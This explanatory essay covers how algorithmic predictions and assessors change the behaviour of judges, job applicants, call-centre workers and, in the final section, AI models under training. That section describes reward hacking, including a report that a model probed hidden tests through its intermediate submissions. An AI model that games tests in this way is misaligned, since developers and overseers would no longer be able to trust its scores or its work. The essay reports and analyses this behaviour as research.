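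Shanghai could randomly choose which judges see the system's prediction before ruling, to test whether the AI-assisted recommendations are better or the judge and the official making the recommendation are anchoring on the same prediction. If judges who haven't seen the prediction also accept more of these recommendations, the recommendations have become more persuasive. If only judges who have seen it accept more, both officials are probably following the prediction.

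Defense lawyers would normally point out facts missing from the data, but according to Wu and Lin, they have no access to the system and often don't know that the prosecutor is using it. Prosecutors can show its prediction to a defendant while negotiating a guilty plea, and such pleas now account for 87 percent of criminal cases in China. Public opinion may not be much of a check either. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments with 7,651 participants, who generally considered decisions by an algorithm less fair than decisions by a person. Having a person review the algorithm's recommendation closed this gap, even when the review was minimal, though among Black liberals it closed the gap only partly.

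### Experiments with American judges

The best experiments come from American bail hearings, where a judge decides whether someone under arrest must deposit money to get out of jail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) tested the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The assessment uses age and roughly eight facts about criminal history to score the risk that a person will miss court or commit a crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation, but calculated it for all of them.

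| | Not shown to the judge (943 cases) | Shown to the judge (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| No cash bail, though the recommendation was for it | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail, though the recommendation was against it | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge agreed with the recommendation 70 percent of the time without seeing it, and about 5.6 percentage points more often when it was visible (standard error 2.0). Seeing it moved some decisions toward cash bail and others away from it, so the judge required cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way. The decisions didn't become measurably more accurate, which is evidence against the judge having learned from the recommendation, although a shift this small might improve accuracy by too little to detect.

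The trial may also understate a tool's effect in a court that uses it in every case. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) presents a model in which judges follow recommendations more readily the more often they see them. This is an assumption rather than a finding, but it would matter in a court that checks every draft.

Kentucky offers better evidence about motives. Judges there already had access to an algorithm's rating of each defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation not to require money bail from anyone rated low or moderate, without changing how the ratings worked. A judge could override it by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". The recommendation covered about 90 percent of cases, but before the law judges had released people without money bail in 32 percent.

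Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that the recommendation changed judges' decisions even though it gave them no new information. The study compared about 131,000 cases from before and after the recommendation took effect, on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. After allowing for judges who had previously ignored the ratings, Albright found that the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in cases close to the line. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points among people with minor charges and no risk factors, who any judge could already see were low risk.

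Albright explains this by blame. Suppose that a judge thinks a defendant has a 25 percent chance of getting into trouble if released. Keeping the person in jail costs the judge 2 units of worry, and a release that goes wrong costs 10 in bad publicity. The expected cost of release is

0.25 × 10 = 2.5

so the judge requires money. If the judge can say that the release followed an official recommendation, the bad publicity may cost only 6, and the expected cost falls to 1.5. The judge now releases the defendant, although the estimate of 25 percent hasn't changed.

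That is close to conformity, since the judge's reason is how the decision will look. But the data fit other explanations too. The recommendation came from the state legislature, so judges may have taken it as a statement of what legislators now wanted, and some may have accepted it to avoid having to give a reason. Albright also describes research by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Piehl on cases where someone had miscalculated the sentence that official guidelines recommended. The mistaken numbers still moved judges' sentences up or down, so those judges weren't learning from a good recommendation, though they may well have thought they were.

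In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review other studies and conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that judges often override them. Judges in Virginia followed sentencing scores less over time, and gave young defendants lighter sentences despite high scores. Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave public defenders software to predict sentences, and in *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms* they called the experiment a failure in some regards.

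Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish the recorded facts that an algorithm uses from facts that only the judge can see, such as remorse. The thief's reason for stealing is also unrecorded. Whether judges should override a prediction depends on how well they use these unrecorded facts. In a study of 62 judges that the review discusses, some predicted better than the algorithm by paying attention to aggravating circumstances. Others did worse, partly because they jailed people with out-of-state addresses, which have little to do with risk. Moving those judges toward the prediction would help defendants. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports the researcher Yi-Jen Ho's conclusion that following AI recommendations reduces imprisonment and reoffending, although racial bias persisted.

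Saving effort doesn't have to pull outcomes toward a prediction either. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly gave some of 1,559 judges in Pakistan an AI assistant. The judges used it mainly to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting. When these judges were also trained on the tool, a district with the median share of them resolved 6.3 percent more cases, and appeals fell slightly. The judges didn't report working longer hours.

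China's alerts warn a judge's superiors, which none of these American systems does. Chinese judges are probably under more pressure as a result, but no experiment has measured how much more.

### Training the model on its own effects

Even a small amount of conformity can add up when the court updates its model, because the new model learns from sentences that the old one influenced. Suppose that every judge gives the 20 thieves with the mitigating fact the lowest sentence that avoids an alert, and keeps giving the other 80 six months. At the end of each year the court retrains the model on that year's sentences. The next prediction is the new average:

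next prediction = 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × (prediction − 1)

In the first year the 20 thieves get 4.4 months. That raises the average to 5.68, so the lowest safe sentence in the second year is 4.68.

| Year | Prediction | Sentence for the 20 thieves | Months too harsh | Average gap from prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before alerts | 5.40 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 5.40 | 4.40 | 1.40 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 5.68 | 4.68 | 1.68 | 0.46 |
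| 3 | 5.74 | 4.74 | 1.74 | 0.41 |
| Eventually | 5.75 | 4.75 | 1.75 | 0.40 |

The sequence settles at a prediction of 5.75 months and a sentence of 4.75, because 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4.75 is again 5.75. By the court's measure, this is an improvement, since the average gap has fallen from 0.96 to 0.40 months and there are no more alerts, but one thief in five now serves 1.75 months longer than deserved.

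Other measures of consistency would also improve. *Research on Artificial Intelligence Assisted Judge Decision-Making* divides the median gap between predicted and actual sentences by the median sentence. For these thefts, that figure would fall from 10 percent to about 4 percent. A judge who looked up similar cases would no longer find a cluster of three-month sentences that might raise a question. A judge who still gave three months would be 2.75 months from the prediction, instead of 2.4.

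The example assumes that every judge conforms. If only half do, the prediction settles at about 5.56 months, and thieves sentenced by the conforming judges get about 4.56 months. The error for each of these thieves is only a little smaller, but it affects half as many people.

### Performative prediction

Computer scientists call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that considers a borrower risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. The paper defines a model as stable if it is the best predictor of the data that its own use produces, so retraining it on that data returns the same model. In the theft example, a prediction of 5.75 months is stable.

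Perdomo and colleagues proved when repeated retraining will reach such a point. The error measure has to be smooth and strongly convex, which means roughly that it has no sudden jumps in slope and curves upward everywhere, like a bowl. People must also not react too strongly to a change in the model. If β measures how quickly the slope of the error can change, γ how sharply the bowl curves at a minimum, and ε how far outcomes move when the model changes by one unit, retraining converges to a single stable point if

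ε < γ / β

For a model that minimizes squared error, such as an average, γ and β are equal, so ε must be below 1. In the theft example, raising the prediction by a month raises 20 of the 100 sentences by a month, so ε is 0.2. Each round of retraining therefore shrinks the distance to 5.75 by four fifths, so the sequence settles quickly.

If every judge copied the prediction, ε would be 1 and the guarantee would fail. Any prediction would then turn out to be correct. A model that started by predicting nine months would be retrained only on nine-month sentences, and would go on predicting nine months. Retraining can also make the predictions swing back and forth forever. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, so each new model is wrong as soon as people respond to it.

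A stable model isn't necessarily the most accurate one. Perdomo and colleagues call a model optimal if it has the lowest error on the data it produces. For the thefts, that model predicts six months. The 80 ordinary sentences then match it exactly, and the other 20 thieves get five months, which is as far from the prediction as the tolerance allows. The average gap is only 0.2 months, but the 20 thieves serve two months too many, because this definition of "optimal" measures only prediction error and not whether a sentence is just.

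Sentencing is a simple version of the problem, because the alerts change the sentences without changing the thefts. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) discusses this case as outcome performativity. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes later proofs of similar results for more complicated settings, including one where people lose trust in inaccurate predictions. If Chinese judges came to ignore the alerts, as Virginia's judges came to rely less on their scores, ε and the drift would both shrink.

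These results are about mathematical models, and no one has shown this drift in a real court. Simulations show it in other settings. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a recommendation system that starts out unbiased, but each decision makes the matching outcome 20 percent more or less likely. After about 10,000 steps of retraining, the system's errors settle at about 0.2 in one direction for one group of users and 0.2 in the opposite direction for the other.

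### How to break the loop

The loop can also improve decisions if people correct the model more often than they copy its mistakes. In *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) had 1,408 people each solve ten puzzles, choosing the most valuable set of items that fit a bag's weight limit. They received suggestions from models of varying quality. People improved on the suggestions of many of the models, so retraining on their answers would raise quality until it settled at about 92 percent of the best possible value. Some people submitted answers worse than the suggestion, and paying them for better answers made no difference. Unlike a judge, though, someone solving a puzzle can add up the values to see which answer is better.

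Sühr and colleagues therefore advise training models on verified decisions. For the thefts, outsiders could decide the cases without seeing the prediction or the judge's sentence, and the court could train the model on their decisions. The prediction would then return to 5.4 months and stay there. The judge would still be under pressure, though, because giving 4.4 months would still avoid an alert.

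Recording the thief's motive removes the pressure on judges, even if the court has only the distorted sentences to train the model on. Suppose the court adds a field for motive once sentences have settled at 4.75 months. The model predicts 4.75 months for thieves with the mitigating motive, so a judge can give 3.75 without triggering an alert. After the next retraining the model predicts 3.75, and the judge can give the 3 months that the thief deserves. A year later the model predicts 3 months. But if judges keep giving the distorted sentences out of habit, the model will keep predicting them even with the new field.

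An easier check is to switch the alerts off in a random tenth of cases and train the model only on those. This works only if the judges know that nobody will receive a warning in those cases. Comparing them with the rest would also show how much the alerts change decisions. If thieves with the mitigating fact get three months when the alerts are off and 4.4 when they are on, the alerts add 1.4 months to their sentences.

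## How workers and applicants present themselves to an AI assessor

Researchers can easily run randomized experiments on job applicants. They tell half of a group that an AI will assess them and the other half that a person will, then compare the answers. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment in a court by randomly switching deviation alerts on and off. Applicants also have more room to adapt than judges do, because much of an application is the applicant's own account of themselves, whereas a judge can change the sentence but not the facts of the case.

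### The cost and gain of changing one feature

Impression management is psychologists' term for people's efforts to control how others see them. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) explain in *AI assessment changes human behavior* that candidates can do this only if they know, or think they know, what the assessor evaluates and can guess which answers will score well.

Computer scientists study a similar behavior under the name "strategic classification", in which people change their features to get a better label from a program that classifies them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt et al., 2015) models this as a game between a Jury, which chooses the rule, and a Contestant, who sees the rule and decides whether a change is worth its cost.

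Suppose that a company's software scores each CV from 0 to 100 on how closely its wording matches the job advertisement, and that the company interviews everyone who scores 70 or more. An interview is worth $100 to a candidate, and each extra point costs $10 worth of time spent rewriting. A candidate who starts at 63 needs seven points, so rewriting brings a net gain of

100 − 7 × 10 = $30

A candidate who starts at 58 would have to spend $120 and doesn't. No one will buy more than ten points, so everyone who starts at 60 or above gets an interview.

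The company can anticipate this rewriting and raise the bar to 80. Only candidates who start at 70 or above will then make the effort to reach it, so the company interviews exactly the people it wanted. But a candidate who starts at 70 now spends $100 on an interview that would have been free if nobody rewrote anything. And the higher bar selects the wrong people if rewriting costs candidates different amounts. For $100, someone who pays $5 a point can gain 20 points and get an interview with a starting score of 60, while someone who pays $20 a point gains only five and misses out with a starting score of 74.

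A real CV has many features, and some are much easier to change than others. Hardt and colleagues proved that when the effort of changing features can take any form, finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no fast method can do it in every case unless P equals NP, which is an open question. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a similar result for the more modest goal of finding a rule that no small change would improve.

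The basic model also assumes that candidates know the rule, but most applicants know at most that an AI is involved and have to guess how it scores them.

### Describing oneself to an AI

Goergen and colleagues ran 12 studies, with 13,342 participants, on how people present themselves to an AI assessor. In one, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college. The researchers told some that an AI would assess their approach to an unspecified task, and others that a person would. People who expected the AI rated their own approach as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59 on a seven-point scale) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82). Each difference is a little over 0.4 standard deviations, a moderate effect.

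The participants also rated how much weight they thought the assessor gave to analytical qualities. Here the gap was far larger, with 5.79 for the AI and 4.19 for the person, though nobody had told them that the AI emphasized these qualities.

Another study added a group who described themselves without expecting to be assessed. They averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale, compared with 5.60 for those expecting a person to assess them and 5.85 for those expecting an AI. People who expected either assessor therefore described themselves as more analytical, but the increase was more than twice as large for the AI. If people are most honest when they don't expect to be assessed, the answers written for an AI were less accurate than those written for a person.

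To find out whether this could affect who gets selected, the researchers had people answer twice, at least four days apart, and considered a hypothetical employer that accepts anyone who scores above 6. At that cutoff, 27 percent would have been selected only if an AI assessed them. Other cutoffs gave similar patterns. Some of the 27 percent probably comes from people answering slightly differently on different days.

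The result also depends on a fixed cutoff score. If an employer instead hired the ten highest scorers, raising everyone's score by the same amount would not change who got in. The selection would change only if some people adjusted more than others, and there is a little evidence that they do. In a sample of 1,166 people representative of the United States, the effect was clear only below the age of about 62. It did not vary reliably with people's knowledge of AI or attitudes toward it.

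Nothing is at stake when people describe themselves on a scale, so the researchers also used a task with a real prize, a place in a paid pool of research participants. People ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to 10 if all four come first, 26 if they come last, and 18 if the person favors neither kind. The median total was 16 for people who expected an algorithm to assess them and 18 for those who expected a person, a small but reliable difference.

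Three further experiments, each with about 2,300 people, used the same ranking task. In two, some participants first had to question their beliefs about the algorithm. In the third, some learned that an AI would do the early assessment and a person would make the final decision.

| What the extra group did or learned | Person assesses | AI assesses | Extra group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong | 20 | 18 | 20 |
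| Wrote why an algorithm might be able to judge emotion and intuition | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| Learned that a person would make the final decision | 20 | 18 | 19 |

(The figures are median totals, and a lower one means a more analytical self-description.)

A few sentences of reflection removed the effect, and a more pointed prompt reversed it. This is good evidence that people were adapting to what they believed the AI rewarded. That belief could easily have been wrong, in which case adapting would have gained them nothing.

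The evidence from real applicants is weaker. Researchers advertised two event-planning jobs on the freelancing site Upwork that were identical except that an AI would assess applicants for one and a human for the other. The 278 applicants described themselves as slightly more analytical to the AI (4.41 against 4.02), but the site did not allow fully random assignment. In a survey of 1,421 people who had taken a recruitment company's game-based test, those who suspected that an algorithm was assessing them reported adapting their behavior more. The correlation was only 0.12, so suspicion accounted for between 1 and 2 percent of the variation in reported adaptation.

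### Writing for the software

Testing companies have used software to grade essays since the 1990s, and people soon learned to exploit it. In 2001 Donald Powers and colleagues at the Educational Testing Service, which runs large American exams, invited experts to write essays that would fool its grading program. Some essays got far higher marks than human readers thought they deserved, including one that repeated the same paragraphs many times. Les Perelman, a writing teacher who had worked at MIT, later built a program with students that turned a few keywords into meaningless essays, and commercial grading software gave those high marks too. These were deliberate attacks by experts, so they don't show how many ordinary students wrote that way.

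Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, interpret the meaning of text much better than those programs. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) tested how people write for these models. They paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 pictures, and told each worker that either ChatGPT or a graduate student would judge whether the captions were interesting, effortful and accurate. A caption earned a dollar if it ranked in the top 30 percent for its picture.

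Workers who expected ChatGPT to assess them wrote longer captions than the other group, averaging 251 characters against 229, but spent less time on each. They pasted text for 20.1 percent of captions, against 10.4 percent for the other group, which suggests that they got more outside help, some of it from chatbots.

The researchers then had ChatGPT and three graduate students grade every caption. ChatGPT gave captions written for a human an average of 6.32 points out of 9, against 6.05 for those written for ChatGPT. Length doesn't explain the gap, because ChatGPT gave about half a point more for every extra 100 characters. The captions written for ChatGPT were 22 characters longer, so they should have scored about 0.11 points higher, but they scored 0.27 points lower. The graduate students gave the captions written for ChatGPT slightly higher marks overall (5.07 against 4.97), but lower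 marks than captions of the same length written for a human.

If these workers were trying to please their assessor, they misjudged it. The graduate students rewarded length about twice as strongly as ChatGPT did, so the longer captions would have raised their scores more with the students. But the workers may not have been trying to please anyone. Workers judged by a person expected more happiness from a high score than those judged by ChatGPT did, so the ChatGPT group may have cared less. Almog and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it.

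Employers will still be tempted to use AI grading because it is cheaper and faster. In the experiment, grading all the captions with ChatGPT cost $11.67 and took a day of programming. The three students took an average of 54 hours each, and their grading cost $6,480.

### Applications that an AI writes and an AI reads

Many applicants now let a chatbot write their applications, and the employer may use the same chatbot to screen them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools became common. Several AI models each wrote a new summary for every résumé from the rest of its contents, then chose between that summary and the original. After adjustment for writing quality, the larger models chose their own summary 67 to 82 percentage points more often than the human one. A gap of 82 points means that a model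 chose its own summary about 91 times out of 100.

Some of the models' preference for their own summaries might reflect better writing that the adjustment missed. But the three models compared with human readers tended to choose their own summaries even when the readers thought the original was better. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the employer's model were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own summaries.

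Employers can reduce the bias. Telling the model to ignore who wrote the text cut it from 82 to 61 points for OpenAI's GPT-4o and from 79 to 30 for Meta's LLaMA-3.3-70B. Letting two small models with little bias vote alongside the main one cut it to 30 points for GPT-4o and 23 for LLaMA.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the screeners were given only the summaries. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, tested newer models in a more realistic setting. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 500 candidates, and nine of those models acted as screeners, scoring the letters from 1 to 10 with and without the CV. When the screeners had only the letter, those written by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above average, and those written by a small model that anyone can run free on a laptop scored 0.53 below. When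 the screeners also had the CV, the largest advantage for any model's letters fell to 0.12 points. By comparison, strong candidates scored 2.25 points higher than moderate ones when judged on their CVs alone.

Qualifications mattered far more than the choice of writing tool, but the tool could still decide close cases. In the worst combination, where strong candidates used a disfavored model and weaker ones used a favored model, about two of every 25 strong candidates lost their place to a weaker one. Applicants who can't afford a subscription would be the most likely to lose out.

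Both studies measured what AI screeners reward, but neither observed applicants adapting to it. To exploit a model's preference for its own text, an applicant would need to know which model the employer uses, and most people probably use a chatbot because it saves time. Pagan and colleagues traced the screeners' preferences largely to how closely a letter matched the job advertisement and how easy it was to read. Neither has much to do with sounding analytical, which Goergen's participants expected AI to reward.

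In the interview example, if a chatbot cuts the cost of earning a point from $10 to 50 cents, every candidate can afford 200 points and pass any cutoff, so the score no longer helps the employer tell candidates apart. Pagan and colleagues cite an analysis of the site Freelancer.com by Galdin and Silbert, who found that widespread AI use had a similar effect on written applications, and that clients hired high-ability workers 19 percent less often as a result.

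### Conversations that software scores

Call centers were among the first workplaces to have software assess what people say. The best experiment predates today's chatbots. Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, studied 265 newly hired debt collectors who each made 100 calls a day. A daily email quoted their mistakes in five of those calls and suggested better wording. The company randomly assigned either an AI or a manager to find each collector's mistakes, and separately chose which of the two to name in the email, so about half the collectors were told the wrong source.

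| Average collected per day (local currency) | Email named the AI | Email named a manager |
|---|---|---|
| AI found the mistakes | 11,212 | 11,882 |
| Manager found the mistakes | 9,994 | 10,489 |

Feedback from the AI raised collections by 12.9 percent, but collectors' belief that the feedback came from the AI lowered them by 5.4 percent. Collectors who thought an AI was assessing them trusted the feedback less and worried more about losing their jobs to it. A company that openly replaced its managers' feedback with the AI's would still have collected about 7 percent more.

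Each email told the collectors what the AI had marked as wrong, so they were adapting to its actual assessments. They also weren't fooling it, since the researchers measured the money collected, which the AI did not score. But the stakes were low, because the managers who gave feedback had no say over promotion or dismissal and the system existed to train people.

Most of the evidence on scores that affect someone's job comes from interviews and trade reports. In a Rest of World article republished by Scroll.in, a call-center worker named Bahala describes software that scores tone, pitch, positive language, interruptions, time on hold and the mood of the call. Bahala nudges customers to say words that score well, such as "perfect" and "great". The worker is adapting to what they have good reason to think the software rewards. This is also gaming, because steering customers into saying "great"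 doesn't make them happier.

According to Futurism, Nell Geiser, research director of the Communications Workers of America union, told Bloomberg that systems can flag the wrong words or even the wrong tone, so workers have to "act like a robot and follow a script". By contrast, *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) lists questions that an AI answers about each call, including one that lowers an agent's score for sounding robotic or scripted.

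A flat voice isn't always strategic, however. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026), people who spoke to an AI interviewer sounded less positive, energetic and assertive than people who spoke to a human one, although no job was at stake. They sounded much the same as people who answered fixed questions with no interviewer. People may just put less feeling into their voices when nobody is listening.

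AI can also check every call, whereas supervisors used to check between 1 and 3 percent, according to CX Today's *The Algorithm Never Blinks*. Customers benefit because agents no longer have a reason to behave well only when a supervisor might be listening. But agents told CX Today that being watched all the time exhausted them, and an interview from the DeGroote School of Business describes how employers who want to dismiss someone for complaining about conditions can search the transcripts for errors, which even the best agents make. The safest call for an agent is therefore probably one that contains nothing to object to, whether or not it solves the customer's problem. No experiment has tested this, and Tsai, in *AI-Powered Performance Feedback*, notes that empirical studies of such systems remain limited.

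### Hidden criteria and published ones

One remedy for gaming is to hide the criteria. For *The Invisible Cage*, Rahman (2021) spent more than three years studying a freelancing platform that did this. Nearly everyone had close to five stars under the old, transparent rating because workers had learned to game it, so clients couldn't use it to tell good freelancers from bad ones. The platform replaced it with a score based on secret criteria.

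In *Opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (2021), a summary for the Marxist Sociology Blog, Rahman writes that some freelancers' scores rose at the end of a project and others' fell, even when the freelancers could see nothing wrong with the work. They could not appeal their scores, and even the highest-rated freelancers couldn't explain them. When freelancers thought they had worked out a rule, the algorithm changed or someone else's experience contradicted it.

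These freelancers were adapting to guesses they could not test. Their reactions depended on how much they needed the platform and whether their score had dropped. Those who relied on it for income and had lost points tried to move clients off the platform, which could get them suspended. Those who had other options looked for work elsewhere. Secrecy made the score harder to game, but it also cost the platform its commission on the work that moved elsewhere.

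The interview example shows both effects. Suppose the bar is 70, but candidates think it is equally likely to be 70 or 90. The candidate who starts at 63 would now have to spend $70 for an even chance of an interview, which is worth only $50, so this candidate gives up. Only people who start at 65 or above still rewrite their CVs to reach 70, so secrecy has halved the range of scores from which people do this. But a candidate who starts at 86 doesn't know that this score already clears the real bar, and wastes $40 on reaching 90 because removing the doubt seems to be worth $50.

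A company can also partly disclose its scoring rule, for example by telling candidates that it is one of several possible rules. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) shows that finding the most useful amount to reveal is NP-hard if candidates can start with any beliefs about the rule.

Laws on AI in hiring mostly favor disclosure. New York City and Illinois require employers to tell candidates about certain uses of AI, and the European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring information about a high-risk system's capabilities and limits. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the Act's high-risk duties until at least December 2027. Goergen's experiments suggest that the least informative notice may be the worst for accuracy, because people who learn only that an AI will assess them guess what it rewards. A follow-up article by the same researchers,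 *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (2025), advises companies to be radically transparent about what the AI evaluates and to check regularly whether candidates are starting to sound alike.

A company loses more by publishing a criterion when people can easily fake it. If it announces that it scores how closely a letter matches the advertisement, it will receive hundreds of matching letters, because a chatbot can write one in seconds. A supervised spreadsheet test is harder to fake, so if the company announces one, some candidates will practice and a few will get better at spreadsheets.

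## When an AI model is the one being scored

Developers train an AI model by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to make high-scoring ones more likely. A job applicant has to decide whether one more point on a CV score is worth $10 of rewriting, but a model in training makes no such decision. Training can produce behavior that looks very much like gaming, even though it doesn't require the model to fear a low score or want a high one.

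### How a score changes a model

Developers call this method reinforcement learning. A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. It writes by choosing each piece of text partly at random, so repeated attempts at one question come out differently. In each round the model makes many attempts and a grader scores them. The grader can be a program that checks answers against a key or runs tests on code. Where there is no clear right answer, it is often another AI model that developers have trained to predict what people would prefer. An algorithm then moves every parameter a little in the direction that raises the expected score:

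new parameters = old parameters + learning rate × slope of the expected score

The slope measures how much the expected score would change if a parameter changed slightly, and the learning rate sets how far to move the parameter. Over many rounds, behavior that scored well becomes more common.

That includes traits the grader never looks at. Suppose a model answers a question 100 times, with 50 long answers and 50 short ones. The grader checks only whether each answer is right, and 60 percent of the long answers are right, against 40 percent of the short ones. The grader therefore rewards 30 long answers and 20 short ones. If the model learned simply to copy its rewarded answers, it would write long ones 60 percent of the time in the next round. Biologists have an equation for this, the Price equation, which tracks how a trait spreads through a population. In its simplest form, it gives the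 same 10 points:

change in the trait's share = covariance of trait and reward / average reward = 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.10

The covariance is the share of answers that are both long and right (0.30) minus the share we would expect if length and correctness were unrelated (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25).

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this on a miniature model with 512 questions and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended on an answer's hidden quality. The researchers also gave the answers a trait that was correlated with quality but did not affect the reward. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and became rarer when it was negative.

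### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a model gets a high training or test score without doing the intended task. For example, developers want code that works, but they usually measure whether it passes a set of tests, which can't cover everything. If an attempt passes without solving the problem, the training algorithm reinforces it just as it would a real solution, because it receives only the score.

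The most advanced AI models can cheat on the tests used to score them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that it had used its intermediate submissions to get information about a task's hidden tests. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

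A better grader reduces the problem, but good graders need correct answers, which are expensive to collect and don't exist for many tasks. Several methods therefore reward a model when its outputs agree with each other.

### Rewarding the most common answer

In test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers each question many times without being given the correct answer, and its most common answer is used as the answer key. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 answers per question and gave a score of 1 to each answer that matched the most common one and 0 to the rest.

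The method worked well in mathematics. On the 2024 problems of the AIME, a hard American competition for high-school students, the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved its score from 12.9 to 40.2 percent. On MATH-500, a broader set of problems, its score rose from 46.7 to 83.4 percent, close to what it reached when the researchers trained it on the real answers. The model was trained on the test questions themselves, without the answers, but it also improved on mathematics tests it hadn't been trained on.

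At the start, the most common answer to an AIME problem was right only 37 percent of the time. The individual rewards were nevertheless right 92 percent of the time, because the wrong answers were scattered. If the true answer is 204 and the most common one is 117, an attempt that says 350 still earns the 0 it deserves. The reward is mistaken only for attempts that say 117 or 204. To get from 37 to 92 percent, those two kinds of attempt can make up only about 13 percent of the answers where the majority is wrong:

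0.37 + 0.63 × (1 − 0.13) ≈ 0.92

That 92 percent makes the signal look better than it is, because when the majority is wrong, every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer. The method still helps overall, presumably because what the model learns from the other questions carries over, and its majority answers become more accurate as it improves.

Training can reinforce an error that many attempts share. Suppose that each round of training doubles the odds of the most common answer. On one question, 15 percent of attempts are right and the wrong ones are spread evenly over 17 different answers, so training favors the right answer. On another, 30 percent are right but 40 percent make the same mistake, and training favors the mistake.

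| Round | Question 1: right answer | Question 2: right answer | Question 2: shared mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| 1 | 26% | 21% | 57% |
| 2 | 41% | 14% | 73% |
| 3 | 59% | 8% | 84% |

The model starts out twice as accurate on the second question and ends up far worse. Its answers to that question also agree with each other more, so someone who saw only the level of agreement would trust the wrong answer more. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loop, in which rewarding a popular wrong answer makes it more popular each round. The sentencing model drifted in a similar way as the court retrained it on sentences the model had already influenced. The paper proposes checking answers with an outside tool before counting the votes.

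More samples would not help with the second question, because the model favors the mistake. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a majority can reflect a systematic bias, and that counting only the winner discards what the other answers could have contributed. According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some errors of this kind can't generally be found or corrected without outside supervision.

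The results of Zuo and colleagues are consistent with this. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 29.1 to 27.7 percent, while five other models gained between 1 and 5 points. The same six models gained between 5 and 27 points on the AIME. GPQA questions have only four answer options, so wrong answers are more likely to match each other than on the AIME, where an answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. The models may also have known less science. Knowledge clearly mattered within mathematics, where a smaller model trained separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500 gained 45 points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest.

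### Labels that predict each other

A second method looks for agreement across different questions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, wanted to train models to judge claims, such as whether a solution to a math problem is correct, without any human labels. Their algorithm tries out sets of true and false labels and keeps those that score well on

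score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Mutual predictability is high when the model can predict each label from all the others. Labels contradict each other if, for example, they mark two different answers to the same problem as true. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose a model must mark four claims as true or false: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on a software test is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Exactly one claim in each opposing pair can be true. Marking the claims false, true, false, true meets this requirement, but so does the reverse, which rates lying and cheating as more harmless. Only the model's understanding of "harmless", learned from its training text, makes the first set of labels more predictable than the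 second.

| Task | Trained on the method's labels | Trained on reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting false answers on topics people often get wrong (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Checking solutions to math problems (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's labels) |

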